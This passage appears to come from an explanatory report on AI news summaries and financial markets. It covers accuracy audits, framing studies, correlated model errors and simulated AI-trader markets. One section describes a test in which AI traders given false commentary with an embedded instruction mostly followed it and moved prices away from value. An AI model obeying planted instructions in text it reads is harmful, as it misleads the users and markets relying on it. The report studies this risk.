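|---|---|---|
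| Unsupported, all topics | 11.0% | 44% |
| Unsupported, business and finance | 8.6% | 36% |
| Unsupported, politics | 6.4% | 28% |
| Contradicted by a cited page, all topics | 2.7% | 13% |

The assumption that errors are independent appears to be wrong. The average overview made about 13 claims. If errors were independent, about 22% of overviews of that length would be fully supported, but 41.9% of all overviews were. Part of the gap arises because overviews vary in length and short ones have fewer chances for error. The rest probably arises because errors cluster, as they would if the system had cited the wrong pages for a whole answer. In 64 overviews, no claim had support. Readers therefore come across a faulty overview less often than independence would imply, but a faulty one tends to contain several errors.

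An unsupported claim can still be true. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella music festival were available on AXS, which may well have been true, although none of the cited pages mentioned that ticketing site. The researchers also couldn't read the social media and video pages that many overviews cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and on related searches that the user didn't make.

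Claims that contradict the cited pages are harder to excuse. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Better sources might not prevent such errors, since Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the cited pages and how faithfully the overviews represented them. Even a claim supported by its source can be false, because the source may be wrong.

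### True but slanted

A summary can pass all these checks and still slant the news, as the line about the minister does. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured how often this happens in 15,499 summaries that 27 language models wrote of BBC articles. Each summary had to be a single sentence, which forces a model to choose what to stress. Three other language models voted on whether each summary presented the story from a particular angle, for example by using loaded words or assigning blame. One article reported that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages in South Africa. The human-written summary reported only that finding, while one model's summary described a growing scandal.

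The voting models made mistakes, so experts in linguistics labelled 320 summaries themselves. They agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts, and found that 16.3% of the summaries with a "not framed" verdict were framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the results:

framing rate = 0.778 × p + 0.163 × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of summaries that the voting models marked as framed. If they marked 60% of a system's summaries, its corrected rate would be 53%, which is about the rate for human-written summaries of political news. Nearly all the larger models exceeded that human rate. In health and science the human rate was only 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Smaller models often scored below the human rate, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any slant.

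The formula can't produce a rate below 16% or above 78%, so it understates the differences between systems. More seriously, the study compares AI summaries with human ones and not with the article, so a model that faithfully passes on an article's slant counts as framing the news. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. Those with extra training on human-written BBC summaries had lower framing rates, so developers can probably reduce the problem.

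In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarize transcripts of 1,000 news interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Depending on the model, the summary's tone (positive, neutral or negative) differed from the interview's in 21.9% to 26.2% of cases. Another language model judged the tone, so some of these differences may be its mistakes.

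Fewer than 1% of the summaries turned a positive interview negative or the reverse. The most common change was from negative to neutral, at 8.9% to 13.1%, then neutral to negative, at 7.3% to 8.6%. The models softened bad news more often than they made neutral news sound bad. This is the opposite of the amplified tone that Kim and colleagues reported for company documents in a paper they later withdrew. The result is mostly of historical interest now, because the models were GPT-3.5 and three small ones from 2024, but the general problem seems to persist. Jordaan (2026) reports in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* that chatbots can get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

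### Newer models and the alternatives to them

Chatbots have become much better at plain facts. In February 2026, researchers asked six of them 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories from six regional editions. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly and Grok 4 95.0%. All six did worst on the Hindi edition, averaging 79.3%. Multiple choice is also easier than ordinary use, and accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

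More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot didn't find a relevant page or answered from a different one on the same subject. When it found the right page, it almost always got the answer right. This suggests that a summary of a given article, such as the bullet points on a Bloomberg Terminal, is safer than an answer for which the system has to find its own sources. But the test covered only specific facts, so it can't show whether summaries leave out something important.

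The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a small mistake. Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%. People who have just read a faulty summary are likely to ask this kind of question. If the factory worker reads in a summary, wrongly, that the second factory is closing and asks a chatbot when, it may give her a date instead of correcting the mistake.

Results vary widely with the questions asked and how strictly the answers are marked. In a May 2026 study, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four leading chatbots, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Neither this figure nor the 95% can safely be taken as the true accuracy of chatbots on the news.

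Defenders of AI summaries also point out that people make mistakes. Journalists misquote, headlines exaggerate, and about half of the human-written political summaries in Pastorino and Moosavi's study were framed. The EBU and BBC accept that every media organisation occasionally makes errors of the kind they tested for, but reply that news organisations have procedures for admitting and correcting them. A newspaper can correct an article for everyone who reads it later, whereas a chatbot writes each answer for one person, and nobody follows up if it was wrong. Still, to show that AI summaries distort the news more than human ones do, journalists would have to rate both without knowing which was which.

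The NPR article reports a test that does compare AI with an alternative, though only for foreign propaganda. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

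The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time, meaning that they challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. NPR also counted how often each tool failed to challenge a story at all, and the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results. The comparison was generous to the search engines, which failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. A search that passed could still have misled a user who clicked on just one link.

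The AI summaries on search pages, which reach many more people than chatbots' answers about the news, did worse at debunking false stories than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures gave useful context and links.

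Useful context can come too late, however. One question was about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that no official source had confirmed the numbers. A shorter summary would probably have left that out.

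## The case that shared AI tools make everyone err together

A test like the EBU and BBC's rates each answer separately, so it can't show whether thousands of people are misled in the same way at the same time. Share prices and election results depend on that as well as on the number of mistakes.

Suppose a thousand investors read about the pump maker's lost contract, and each estimates what the share is now worth. The right answer is 90, and a typical investor is off by 10, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, most of the error cancels, and the average estimate is off by only about 0.3. Then all thousand switch to the same AI summary, which leads them all to the same estimate, typically off by 3. Each investor's error is now about a third of what it was, but the error in the average is nearly ten times larger, because identical errors can't cancel.

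Votes work the same way. Suppose that 1,001 people in the factory town each have a 60% chance of judging correctly whether the minister broke his promise. If they judge independently, the majority is almost certain to be right. If they all adopt the answer of one chatbot that is right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong one time in ten. A tool can therefore be more accurate than every one of its users and still make the majority less accurate, so people who make this case don't have to show that AI summaries are bad.

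Errors caused by a shared AI summary differ from ordinary herding, in which people disregard what they know and copy one another. Two investors who can't see each other's trades can't herd, but they can still make the same mistake if they read the same summary and it left out how little profit a contract brought in.

Market participants consulted for the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 named herding and market concentration as a key risk of AI, especially if trading strategies came largely from open-source models trained on similar data. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), firms that rely on a few models or data sets could take similar positions, and if a shock forced them all to sell together, they would push prices down further. The Bank adds that AI could also make clients' holdings less alike by helping investment managers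 tailor products to each client.

None of these bodies has documented such an episode. The IMF judged in 2024 that the risks to financial stability "appear contained". The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found "still little empirical evidence" that AI-driven correlations affect markets. However, few of the authorities it surveyed collect data on the problem, which partly explains the lack of evidence. An outage study described later offers some evidence that AI tools synchronize retail investors' trades. More recently, the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers about the risks of frontier AI models and highlighted cyber risk in particular (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

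### How much a crowd loses

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put the argument into a formula:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

N is the number of people. σ² is the variance of one person's error, and σ, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error. ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone always errs alike. Ross and colleagues apply the formula to trades, where the "error" is the part of a trader's order that doesn't respond to the gap between the price and the asset's true value.

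The formula follows from squaring the sum of everyone's errors. The result contains the squares of the N individual errors, which average σ² each, and N(N − 1) products of two different people's errors, which average ρσ² each. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second doesn't contain N, so adding people doesn't reduce it.

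If 1,000 people (N = 1,000) each make an error with variance σ² = 1, and their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the variance of their average error is 0.001 and the standard deviation is about 0.03. With ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.0007 + 0.3 = 0.3007 and the standard deviation is about 0.55. At that correlation, the average estimate of a thousand people, or even a million, is only about as accurate as that of three or four people whose errors are unrelated.

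The comparison with ρ = 0 flatters the world before AI, though. People's errors were never unrelated, because they read the same news agency reports and have many of the same biases. If their mistakes had cancelled, share prices would not have drifted for weeks after earnings announcements. A fairer comparison gives people some correlation of their own and lets the AI tool make each of them more accurate:

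| A thousand people | σ | ρ | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unrelated errors | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| No AI, slightly related errors | 1 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Shared AI tool, no gain in individual accuracy | 1 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Shared AI tool that cuts individual errors by two-thirds | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

The crowd in the last row does better than people without AI whose errors are slightly correlated, but much worse than people whose errors are independent. A large crowd's accuracy depends on the product ρσ², so if AI triples the correlation, it has to cut the typical individual error by more than 42% for the crowd to become more accurate.

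The loss is also smaller if only some people use the tool. Suppose 100 of the thousand people use it, their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and they become no more accurate, while everyone else's errors are unrelated. The typical error of the average is then about 0.06, which is double what it would be without AI but far below the 0.55 when everyone uses the tool. The Reuters Institute found that about 10% of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, so the effect of chatbots on public opinion is probably closer to 0.06 than to 0.55, although search summaries reach many more people.

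### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Even models from different companies may make similar errors. To test this, Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then measured how strongly the remainders were correlated across models. Averaging over any number of models would still leave about half of a single model's variance, which implies a ρ of nearly 0.5. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, while sharing a developer made no detectable difference. If this is right, spreading business across several AI companies gives little protection against shared errors, and the problem grows as models improve.

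The evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent. The remainders also aren't all errors. A sensible trader responds to analysts' views as well as to the gap, so two capable models that both do this will look correlated, while a weak model's erratic trades won't match any other model's. Part of the rise in correlation may therefore come from better models being less erratic.

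Tests with a known right answer avoid that difficulty. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Ross and colleagues cite. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time. Some agreement is inevitable when a question has only a few tempting wrong answers, but other researchers cited by Ross and colleagues found that this kind of agreement also rises with capability. Chatbots have shared errors about news too. In the EBU and BBC's test, three of the four chatbots still named Pope Francis as pope after he had died.

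Models also share a bias that matters to investors. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten shares by how they expected them to perform over the coming week. They gave GPT-4o the shares' returns for the previous 12 weeks, without names, and asked it to rank the shares. GPT-4o put too much weight on the latest returns. Shares that have just risen tend to fall back over such short periods, so its rankings did worse than random ones would have. Asking GPT-4o to first reflect on research about this bias was the most effective change to the instructions, but it reduced the bias by only about 30%.

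As a check, Chen and colleagues asked two other models to forecast the whole American stock market. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 0.67, and both sets projected recent returns forward in much the same way as GPT-4o's. This is useful evidence of a common bias, but it comes from a single task that used numbers rather than news. People also extrapolate from recent returns, so an investor who turns to AI may be replacing one widely shared error with a similar one.

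GPT-4o was also too optimistic. It forecast an average monthly return of 2.0% on a random sample of shares, when the actual average was 1.12%. The formula leaves out this kind of error because it assumes that errors average zero over time. A bias that is always in the same direction carries over in full to the average forecast of everyone who relies on the model.

### Models that disagree about the same headline

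In Cheng and colleagues' study, six AI models gave differing forecasts from the same headline, which is evidence against a single AI reading of the news. The headline reported that the cinema chain AMC had sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture and switched to a licensing deal. OpenAI's and Google's models predicted that this would be bad for the share price the next day. The other four predicted it would be good, including Microsoft's service, which also runs on an OpenAI model. In the forecasts for the next month, OpenAI's and Google's models switched to "good" and Mistral's switched from "good" to "bad".

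To see how typical this was, Cheng and colleagues coded the six models' answers to 133,867 headlines from 2023 and 2024 as 1 for bad, 2 for unknown and 3 for good. The standard deviation across the models averaged 0.30 for the next day and 0.71 for the next week. The smallest possible disagreement, such as five answers of "good" and one of "unknown", gives a standard deviation of 0.41, and an even split between "good" and "unknown" gives 0.55. Disagreement about the next day was therefore usually slight, and the six must have agreed completely on at least a quarter of the headlines. A short-term trader would have got much the same advice from any of them on most headlines, but the advice would have varied far more for an investor looking a week ahead.

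Models that gave different verdicts also tended to give different reasons, so their disagreements were not random. Anthropic's model had the most distinctive style of reasoning, while Google's, Meta's and Mistral's were close to one another. If Ross and colleagues are right that agreement rises with capability, newer models will disagree less than these did.

Two models can disagree often and still share much of their error. If their errors follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3, they err in opposite directions about 40% of the time, yet that correlation is enough to keep the average error of a thousand users at 0.55. Cheng and colleagues measured how far the answers differed from one another, but estimating the correlation ρ also requires knowing how far each answer was from the truth.

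A variety of AI models reduces the crowd's error only if people use different ones. Ross and colleagues divide the shared error into a part that comes from the family of models and a part that comes from information everyone receives. Suppose that these make up 20% and 10% of the total variance. The errors of two people then have a correlation of 0.3 if they use the same family and 0.1 if they use different ones. According to market estimates from May 2025 that Cheng and colleagues quote, ChatGPT had about 60% of American chatbot users and Microsoft's Copilot, which relies on OpenAI's models, had another 14%. With those shares, two randomly chosen users have a 57% chance of relying on the same family. The average correlation is about 0.21, and the typical error of the crowd is 0.46, compared with 0.55 if everyone used the same family. Even if no two people used the same family, it would still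 be about 0.32, because they would all be reading the same news.

Disagreement between models can also cause mispricing. In Cheng and colleagues' data, a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement was associated with returns 0.12% lower over the rest of the week, after the first day. They attribute this to the difficulty of short selling, which lets optimists set a price that later falls. The link was 67% weaker while ChatGPT was offline, which suggests that AI use was at least partly responsible for it. If investors use many different AI advisers, they may therefore avoid mispricing from shared errors but suffer mispricing from disagreement.

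### Markets full of AI traders

Correlated behaviour is harmful only when it is wrong. Ross and colleagues showed this by simulating a market in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of a single language model, each given a slightly noisy estimate of the true value, traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. As the AI traders replaced the random ones, the price followed the value more closely with all three models tested. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and value ranged from 1.3 for a Gemini model to 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's gap was larger mainly because it placed smaller orders when it saw a difference between price and value.

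The researchers then gave every AI trader the same eight pieces of commentary in each round, all falsely claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the traders to use a lower one. Adding AI traders now moved the price further from the true value instead of closer to it, and in markets with only AI traders the average error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Every order the AI traders placed had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was ordinary and mixed, but with the false commentary only 68% of the Gemini model's orders did so, along with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

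This bears directly on AI summaries, because readers of the same summary also receive the same text. But the test was severe. The commentary contained an instruction as well as a falsehood, so the result partly measures how readily the models followed instructions. The market also had no better-informed traders who could trade against the models. The researchers ran each condition only three times with the false commentary and five times in the earlier test, and they never put different models in the same market.

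*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) did mix models. It used a classic experiment in which people reliably produce price bubbles. Traders choose between cash, which earns 5% interest per period, and an asset that pays either 0.4 or 1 per period with equal probability, for an average of 0.7. The asset is always worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14, and traders can redeem it for that amount at the end. In markets with 20 copies of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o typically kept the price within 1 of the true value. The price was off by about 5 with GPT-3.5 and about 4 with Grok-2, and both models produced bubbles. The average price in 19 human markets was off by about 21.

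When Henning and colleagues put six models into one market, the price stayed near 14 in two runs out of three and formed a bubble in the other, so mixing models did not guarantee stability. These models are now well out of date. More importantly, anyone can calculate the asset's value with a single division. The models' strategies also varied less than people's, which is harmless when all the models have found the right answer. There is no such formula for pricing news of a lost contract, so the same lack of variety could do damage there.

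Copying is a separate matter, and in one laboratory test AI traders did it less than professionals. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used four language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader sees what earlier traders did and receives a private signal, right 70% of the time, about whether an asset is worth 0 or 100. A trader is in a "cascade" if they would make the same trade whatever the signal, so others cannot infer the signal from that trade. In the simplest version, 19% of the professionals' decisions and 9% of the models' were cascades. All of the models' cascades went against the trend. In a second version, the figures were 12% for the professionals and zero for the models.

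In that second version, however, following the crowd would often have been profitable. Prices adjusted slowly because the dealer who set them didn't know whether there had been any news. In one session, four traders had bought and one had sold, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it would sell. It had ignored the earlier trades, which contained information from other traders' signals. Given those trades, the asset was worth 83, and the model should have bought. Each model could have profited by following the crowd in between 22% and 47% of its decisions, but none of the four models, which came from three companies, ever did. The experiment therefore found a correlated error even though it found little herding. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximize profit, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions.

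The traders in the experiment also had an independence that readers of the same news lack, because each trader's private signal was drawn separately. Relying on those signals kept their decisions varied. When people ask an AI about a public news report, its interpretation takes the place of the private signal, and everyone who asks the same AI may receive the same interpretation.

Hansen and Lee found another shared weakness when they changed the signals' colours. The models followed their signal in 98.5% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad, but in only 51% when the colours were swapped. In 25% of decisions with swapped colours, the models bought on bad news and sold on good, although the instructions explained what each colour meant. The finance professionals, who saw neutral colours, made that mistake in 0.5% of decisions in the second version of the original experiment.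 The models had presumably learned the usual meaning of red and green from human writing, and models from different companies would pick up the same misleading associations about the news from that source.

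## The case that the effect depends on who uses the tools and who is watching

In Ross and colleagues' simulated markets, the same language models kept the price close to an asset's value when the commentary was ordinary and pushed it far away when the commentary was false. People who hold the fourth view think this result applies to AI in general. It makes it easier to work out what a filing means, but also to make a weak company sound exciting. Which effect matters more depends on who is writing, who is reading, and whether anyone better informed can correct the text or trade against the mistake.

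The view that the effect depends on who uses the tools and who is watching can be too vague to disprove. It is useful only if its supporters specify in advance where AI should help and where it should harm.

### Two websites for investors

In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) expected AI to inform investors on Seeking Alpha and mislead them on WallStreetBets. Seeking Alpha publishes investment analysis for subscribers, and more than 60 editors review every article before it appears. The site pays its authors and makes them disclose any shares they hold in the companies they cover. On WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for memes and risky bets, posts appear instantly and the reward is popularity. The average private user of Seeking Alpha is 46 and has a household income of $321,000. In a 2020 survey of WallStreetBets users, 72% were under 29 and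 nearly half earned less than $50,000. The researchers studied opinion pieces rather than AI summaries, but these also come between the news and the people who trade on it.

The study covers texts from June 2022 to December 2024. Its main tests start after ChatGPT's release and use 57,581 articles from Seeking Alpha and 64,848 posts and comments from WallStreetBets. The researchers identified AI writing with GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable the wording is and how much it varies. In a trial on 2,000 human texts from before ChatGPT and 17,124 AI imitations, it classified 98% correctly. Labelling every text as AI would have scored about 90%, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. Better evidence for the detector is that its estimates of the share of AI writing on both sites were close to zero until ChatGPT came out. The estimate for Seeking Alpha then rose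 to 13.7% in late 2023, when the site banned AI articles, and fell to about 3%. The estimate for WallStreetBets reached about 7% by the end of 2024.

Authors on the two sites turned to AI at different times. On Seeking Alpha, the estimated probability of AI use was 22% higher when an author wrote about a company for the first time in six months, although the gap shrank to about 5% when the researchers compared authors only with themselves. On WallStreetBets, it was 44% to 55% higher after a surge of buying by retail investors. What followed the AI texts differed too:

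| Outcome | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| Next week's return after a more positive text, AI compared with human | 35 basis points higher | No clear difference |
| Disagreement among comments | 10% lower | No clear change |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 5.3% narrower | No clear change |
| Trading volume | No clear change | Higher |
| Volatility | No clear change | Higher (weak evidence) |
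| Odds of a lottery-like jump within five days | 28.5% lower (weak evidence) | 44% higher |

A lottery-like jump is a share's largest daily gain in 21 trading days, provided it also ranks in the top tenth compared with other shares' largest gains.

The 35 basis points are the difference between the returns that went with AI and human articles when the tone of each was one standard deviation more positive. Returns were about 20 basis points higher for the more positive AI articles and about 15 lower for the more positive human ones. Hirshleifer and colleagues found no statistically significant reversal in the second week, and took this as a sign that the AI articles contained real information. But adding up their estimates for that week gives a return about 20 basis points lower after a more positive AI article, which would cancel the first week's gain. Although that estimate is imprecise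 and may be due to chance, it means the evidence against a reversal is weak.

Less disagreement among commenters is not clearly good either, since they may agree because an AI article clarified a company's results or because it led them all to the same mistake. Disagreement may also be lower simply because AI articles attracted 6% to 7% fewer comments than human ones. A quarter of Seeking Alpha articles got at most one comment, which is too few for commenters to disagree with each other.

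On WallStreetBets, comments followed the tone of the original post two to three times as strongly when AI had written the post. The researchers call this sentiment contagion. They found no such increase on Seeking Alpha, but comments there already followed the tone of human articles at least as closely as WallStreetBets comments followed AI posts. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured tone with a different dictionary on each site. Still, the results don't suggest that Seeking Alpha's readers are harder to sway.

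### Editors, readers or shares

The two sites differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show which difference matters. Seeking Alpha's editors may have rejected the worst AI articles, in which case its results reflect both AI and editing. Its readers may be better at ignoring nonsense. Or the shares may explain the difference, because Seeking Alpha covers smaller companies with less news and fewer analysts. Lopez-Lira and Tang found that small companies' prices were the slowest to absorb news. A competent article about such a company has more to add than a post about a share that is already widely followed.

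On WallStreetBets, AI posts tend to follow heavy retail buying, which may itself lead to price jumps. The researchers' test of lottery-like jumps controls for a share's recent return, its volatility and the number of posts about it, but not for that buying. So the AI posts may reflect excitement about the share rather than cause the jumps. The estimate is also imprecise, because the data fit anything from almost no increase in the odds of a jump to a doubling.

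The contrast between the sites mostly disappears in a test of whether retail investors' buying predicted returns better on days with AI texts. In the combined analysis of both sites, a one-standard-deviation increase in net buying was associated with an extra 44 basis points of return over the next five days if Seeking Alpha had published an AI article. The figure for WallStreetBets was 48, but that estimate is so noisy that the true value could easily be zero. These results don't show that AI made retail trading better informed on one site and not on the other.

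Seeking Alpha's ban changed the rules while the audience stayed much the same, so it might have helped to separate the effect of editing from that of readership. But too few AI articles remained afterwards for a strong test, and the before-and-after comparison covered authors and comments, not share prices. A better experiment would show the same AI texts to both audiences, with and without editing. The study's observational evidence links AI text to different outcomes in different places, and Hirshleifer and colleagues describe these links as associations.

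### When false stories pay

Hirshleifer and colleagues took their prediction largely from a model in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*. In the model, publishers earn money from visits and can produce true or false stories. Some readers can tell the difference and ignore the false ones. Let ω be the share of readers who can do this, and θ the cost of a false story as a fraction of the cost of a true one. If both groups value new information equally, and everyone else prints the truth, a false story earns 1 − ω of what a true one earns. It doesn't pay when that is less than its relative cost:

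1 − ω < θ, or equivalently ω + θ > 1

Suppose 60% of readers can spot false stories, which cost half as much to produce as true ones. A false story then earns 40% of what a true one earns but costs 50% as much, so publishers print only true stories. If AI cuts the relative cost to 20%, false stories become more profitable, and publishers keep switching to them until true stories are scarce enough to be equally profitable. If reading time responds to the amount of news as Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume in their diagrams, 86% of new stories would then be false. That is not a sensible forecast, partly because the model leaves out reputation, which gives real publishers another reason to avoid lies. But the model does show that the effect of the same fall in cost depends on readers, because if 85% of them could spot false stories, publishers would still print only true ones.

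Seeking Alpha fits the safer case, because its editors make falsehoods harder to publish and its readers may be better at recognising them. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think AI could raise or lower ω, since it can help people check stories or disguise false ones. They expect the disguising effect to be stronger for now, though this is a judgement and not a result of the model.

According to Hirshleifer and colleagues, the theoretical paper *AI and Social Media* (2025) by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius shows how platforms' use of AI can lead to manipulative persuasion and push people's beliefs further apart. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that chatbots and similar tools may currently do the opposite, because they give everyone much the same neutral synthesis. If so, the uniformity that makes people's errors correlated also reduces polarization.

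### Who pays to find things out

A well-informed trader can correct a price only if someone has made the effort to become well informed. In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that this limits how efficient a market can be. As Fortune (2026) summarises the argument, if prices reflected all available information, nobody would have reason to pay to collect it, and the information that made prices efficient would disappear.

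Suppose a trader could spend $50,000 on counting the lorries that leave the pump maker's factory. If the share price reflected what she had learned before she could sell, she would have wasted the money. She therefore wouldn't count the lorries, and the price couldn't reflect information that nobody had. Traders will collect such information only if prices stay wrong by enough, for long enough, to cover the cost. The falling profits from trading on GPT-4's reading of headlines may mean that prices reflect public news sooner, but they don't necessarily mean that prices contain more information overall.

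Stiglitz told Fortune that his paper with Ventura-Bolet extends this argument to AI. In the paper, news publishers are the ones who pay to find things out, and they lose visits when readers get the same facts from an AI intermediary. If the share of reading time spent with intermediaries rose from 20% to 40%, the values in the paper's diagrams imply that publishers would immediately produce a quarter less new information. Output would then recover slightly, because new information is worth more when less is already known, but the stock of useful knowledge would still end up about a fifth smaller. But AI also helps each reader use more of what is already known, so Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet conclude that readers could end up either better or worse informed.

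They also argue that more accurate AI could make the problem worse. Errors such as those the EBU and BBC found give people a reason to visit the original source. If the answers become reliable enough, people will no longer have that reason, and publishers will lose much of their income.

### What a price reveals when traders have better AI

Prices may come to contain less new information even if nobody stops looking for it. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) models investors who all have access to the same public records and each have a private clue about what a company is worth. Better AI lets an investor extract more from the public records but doesn't improve the private clue.

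Suppose one investor has counted the lorries and another has an AI system that works out from old filings and trade statistics that the pump maker's orders are probably falling. Both sell, and both push the price down, but only the first has added a fact that was not already public. Now give the first investor the same AI. It already expects weak orders, so the lorry count changes her forecast by less than before. In the model, the amount by which her trade responds to the clue is

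β / (γv)

where β is the clue's weight in her forecast, γ is her caution about risk, and v is the uncertainty that remains. Better AI lowers β, which weakens the response, but also lowers v, which makes her willing to take larger positions.

The simplest market in Shimao's supplement shows how these effects compare. The company's value has a part that good AI can work out from public data and a part that it can't, each with a variance of 1. The clue measures the total with an error variance of 1, and chance events add a variance of 0.1 to what the share pays. Setting aside for the moment what investors learn from the price, and taking γ as 1, the sums are:

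| | Weight on the clue (β) | Remaining uncertainty (v) | Response to the clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic AI | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Better AI | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The weight on the clue falls by a quarter. Larger positions offset most of that, but the response is still about 4% weaker. Shimao proves that the response weakens overall under fairly general conditions, provided the clue is about whatever determines the share's payoff.

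When trades respond less to private clues, those clues become harder to distinguish from random buying and selling. Shimao uses precision to measure how clearly the price reveals the clues. In one example, precision falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when some investors first deploy better AI, then to 2.07 once everyone has retrained their forecasts on the new prices, a total loss of about 16%. Much of the second drop can come from investors who never upgraded, because they learn to rely more on the price, which now reflects other people's AI, and less on their own clues.

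The same price can become more useful to someone with weaker tools, because it passes on analysis that they couldn't do themselves. Shimao separates the two effects with an identity from information theory:

I(θ; p | F) = I(θ; p | U) + [I(θ; U | F) − I(θ; U | F, p)]

Here θ is the condition that investors want to know, p is the price, F is what a limited observer can extract from public records, and U is what an advanced observer can extract from them. I stands for a reduction in uncertainty. The left side is how much the limited observer learns from the price. The first term on the right is the new information that the price gives someone who has already done the advanced analysis. The bracketed term is shared analysis, which is the value of the advanced analysis to the limited observer before seeing the price, minus its value afterwards.

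In the simple market, before anyone has upgraded, the limited observer learns 0.43 units from the price, of which 0.26 are new information. The other 0.17 are part of what the advanced analysis would provide, since that analysis would be worth 0.35 to this observer without the price and 0.18 with it. As investors begin to upgrade, the new information shrinks, but the analysis passed on through the price grows by a larger amount.

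In a larger version of the market, the spread of advanced AI reduces what advanced observers learn from the price by about 13% and raises what limited observers learn by about 36%. Shimao also trained neural networks to trade with one another and found changes in the same directions, a 6.8% loss and a 12.4% gain. This suggests one way a retail investor who reads only a summary might benefit from professionals' AI without using it. The price of the pump maker's share would already reflect much of what the summary left out, as long as that information was in the public records.

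The model also gives a reason why investors might not all buy the most powerful AI. As more of them upgrade, the benefit of upgrading falls by more than half, from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's units of money, because the price already reflects much of what the extra computing would find. Wang found in the outage study, described later, that the gains from AI peak at partial adoption.

This resembles the Grossman and Stiglitz argument, except that the investors in Shimao's model get their private clues free and can't choose to stop collecting them. In reality, someone has to pay to count the lorries. If better AI makes the count less valuable, fewer people will probably bother, and prices would lose more new information than the model predicts. Some traders might instead put more effort into finding facts that no public record contains, since AI can't work those out. The model can't show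 which would happen.

### Checks on real companies and language models

Shimao looked for similar patterns outside the simulated markets. One test used public data to predict how far American companies' quarterly earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. It covered 58,807 observations from 2018 to 2025 that were not used to train the statistical models. A limited model used a short history, and a richer one used a longer history and more complex patterns. Shimao then gave both models the share price, market value and latest monthly return, which reduced the limited model's squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%.

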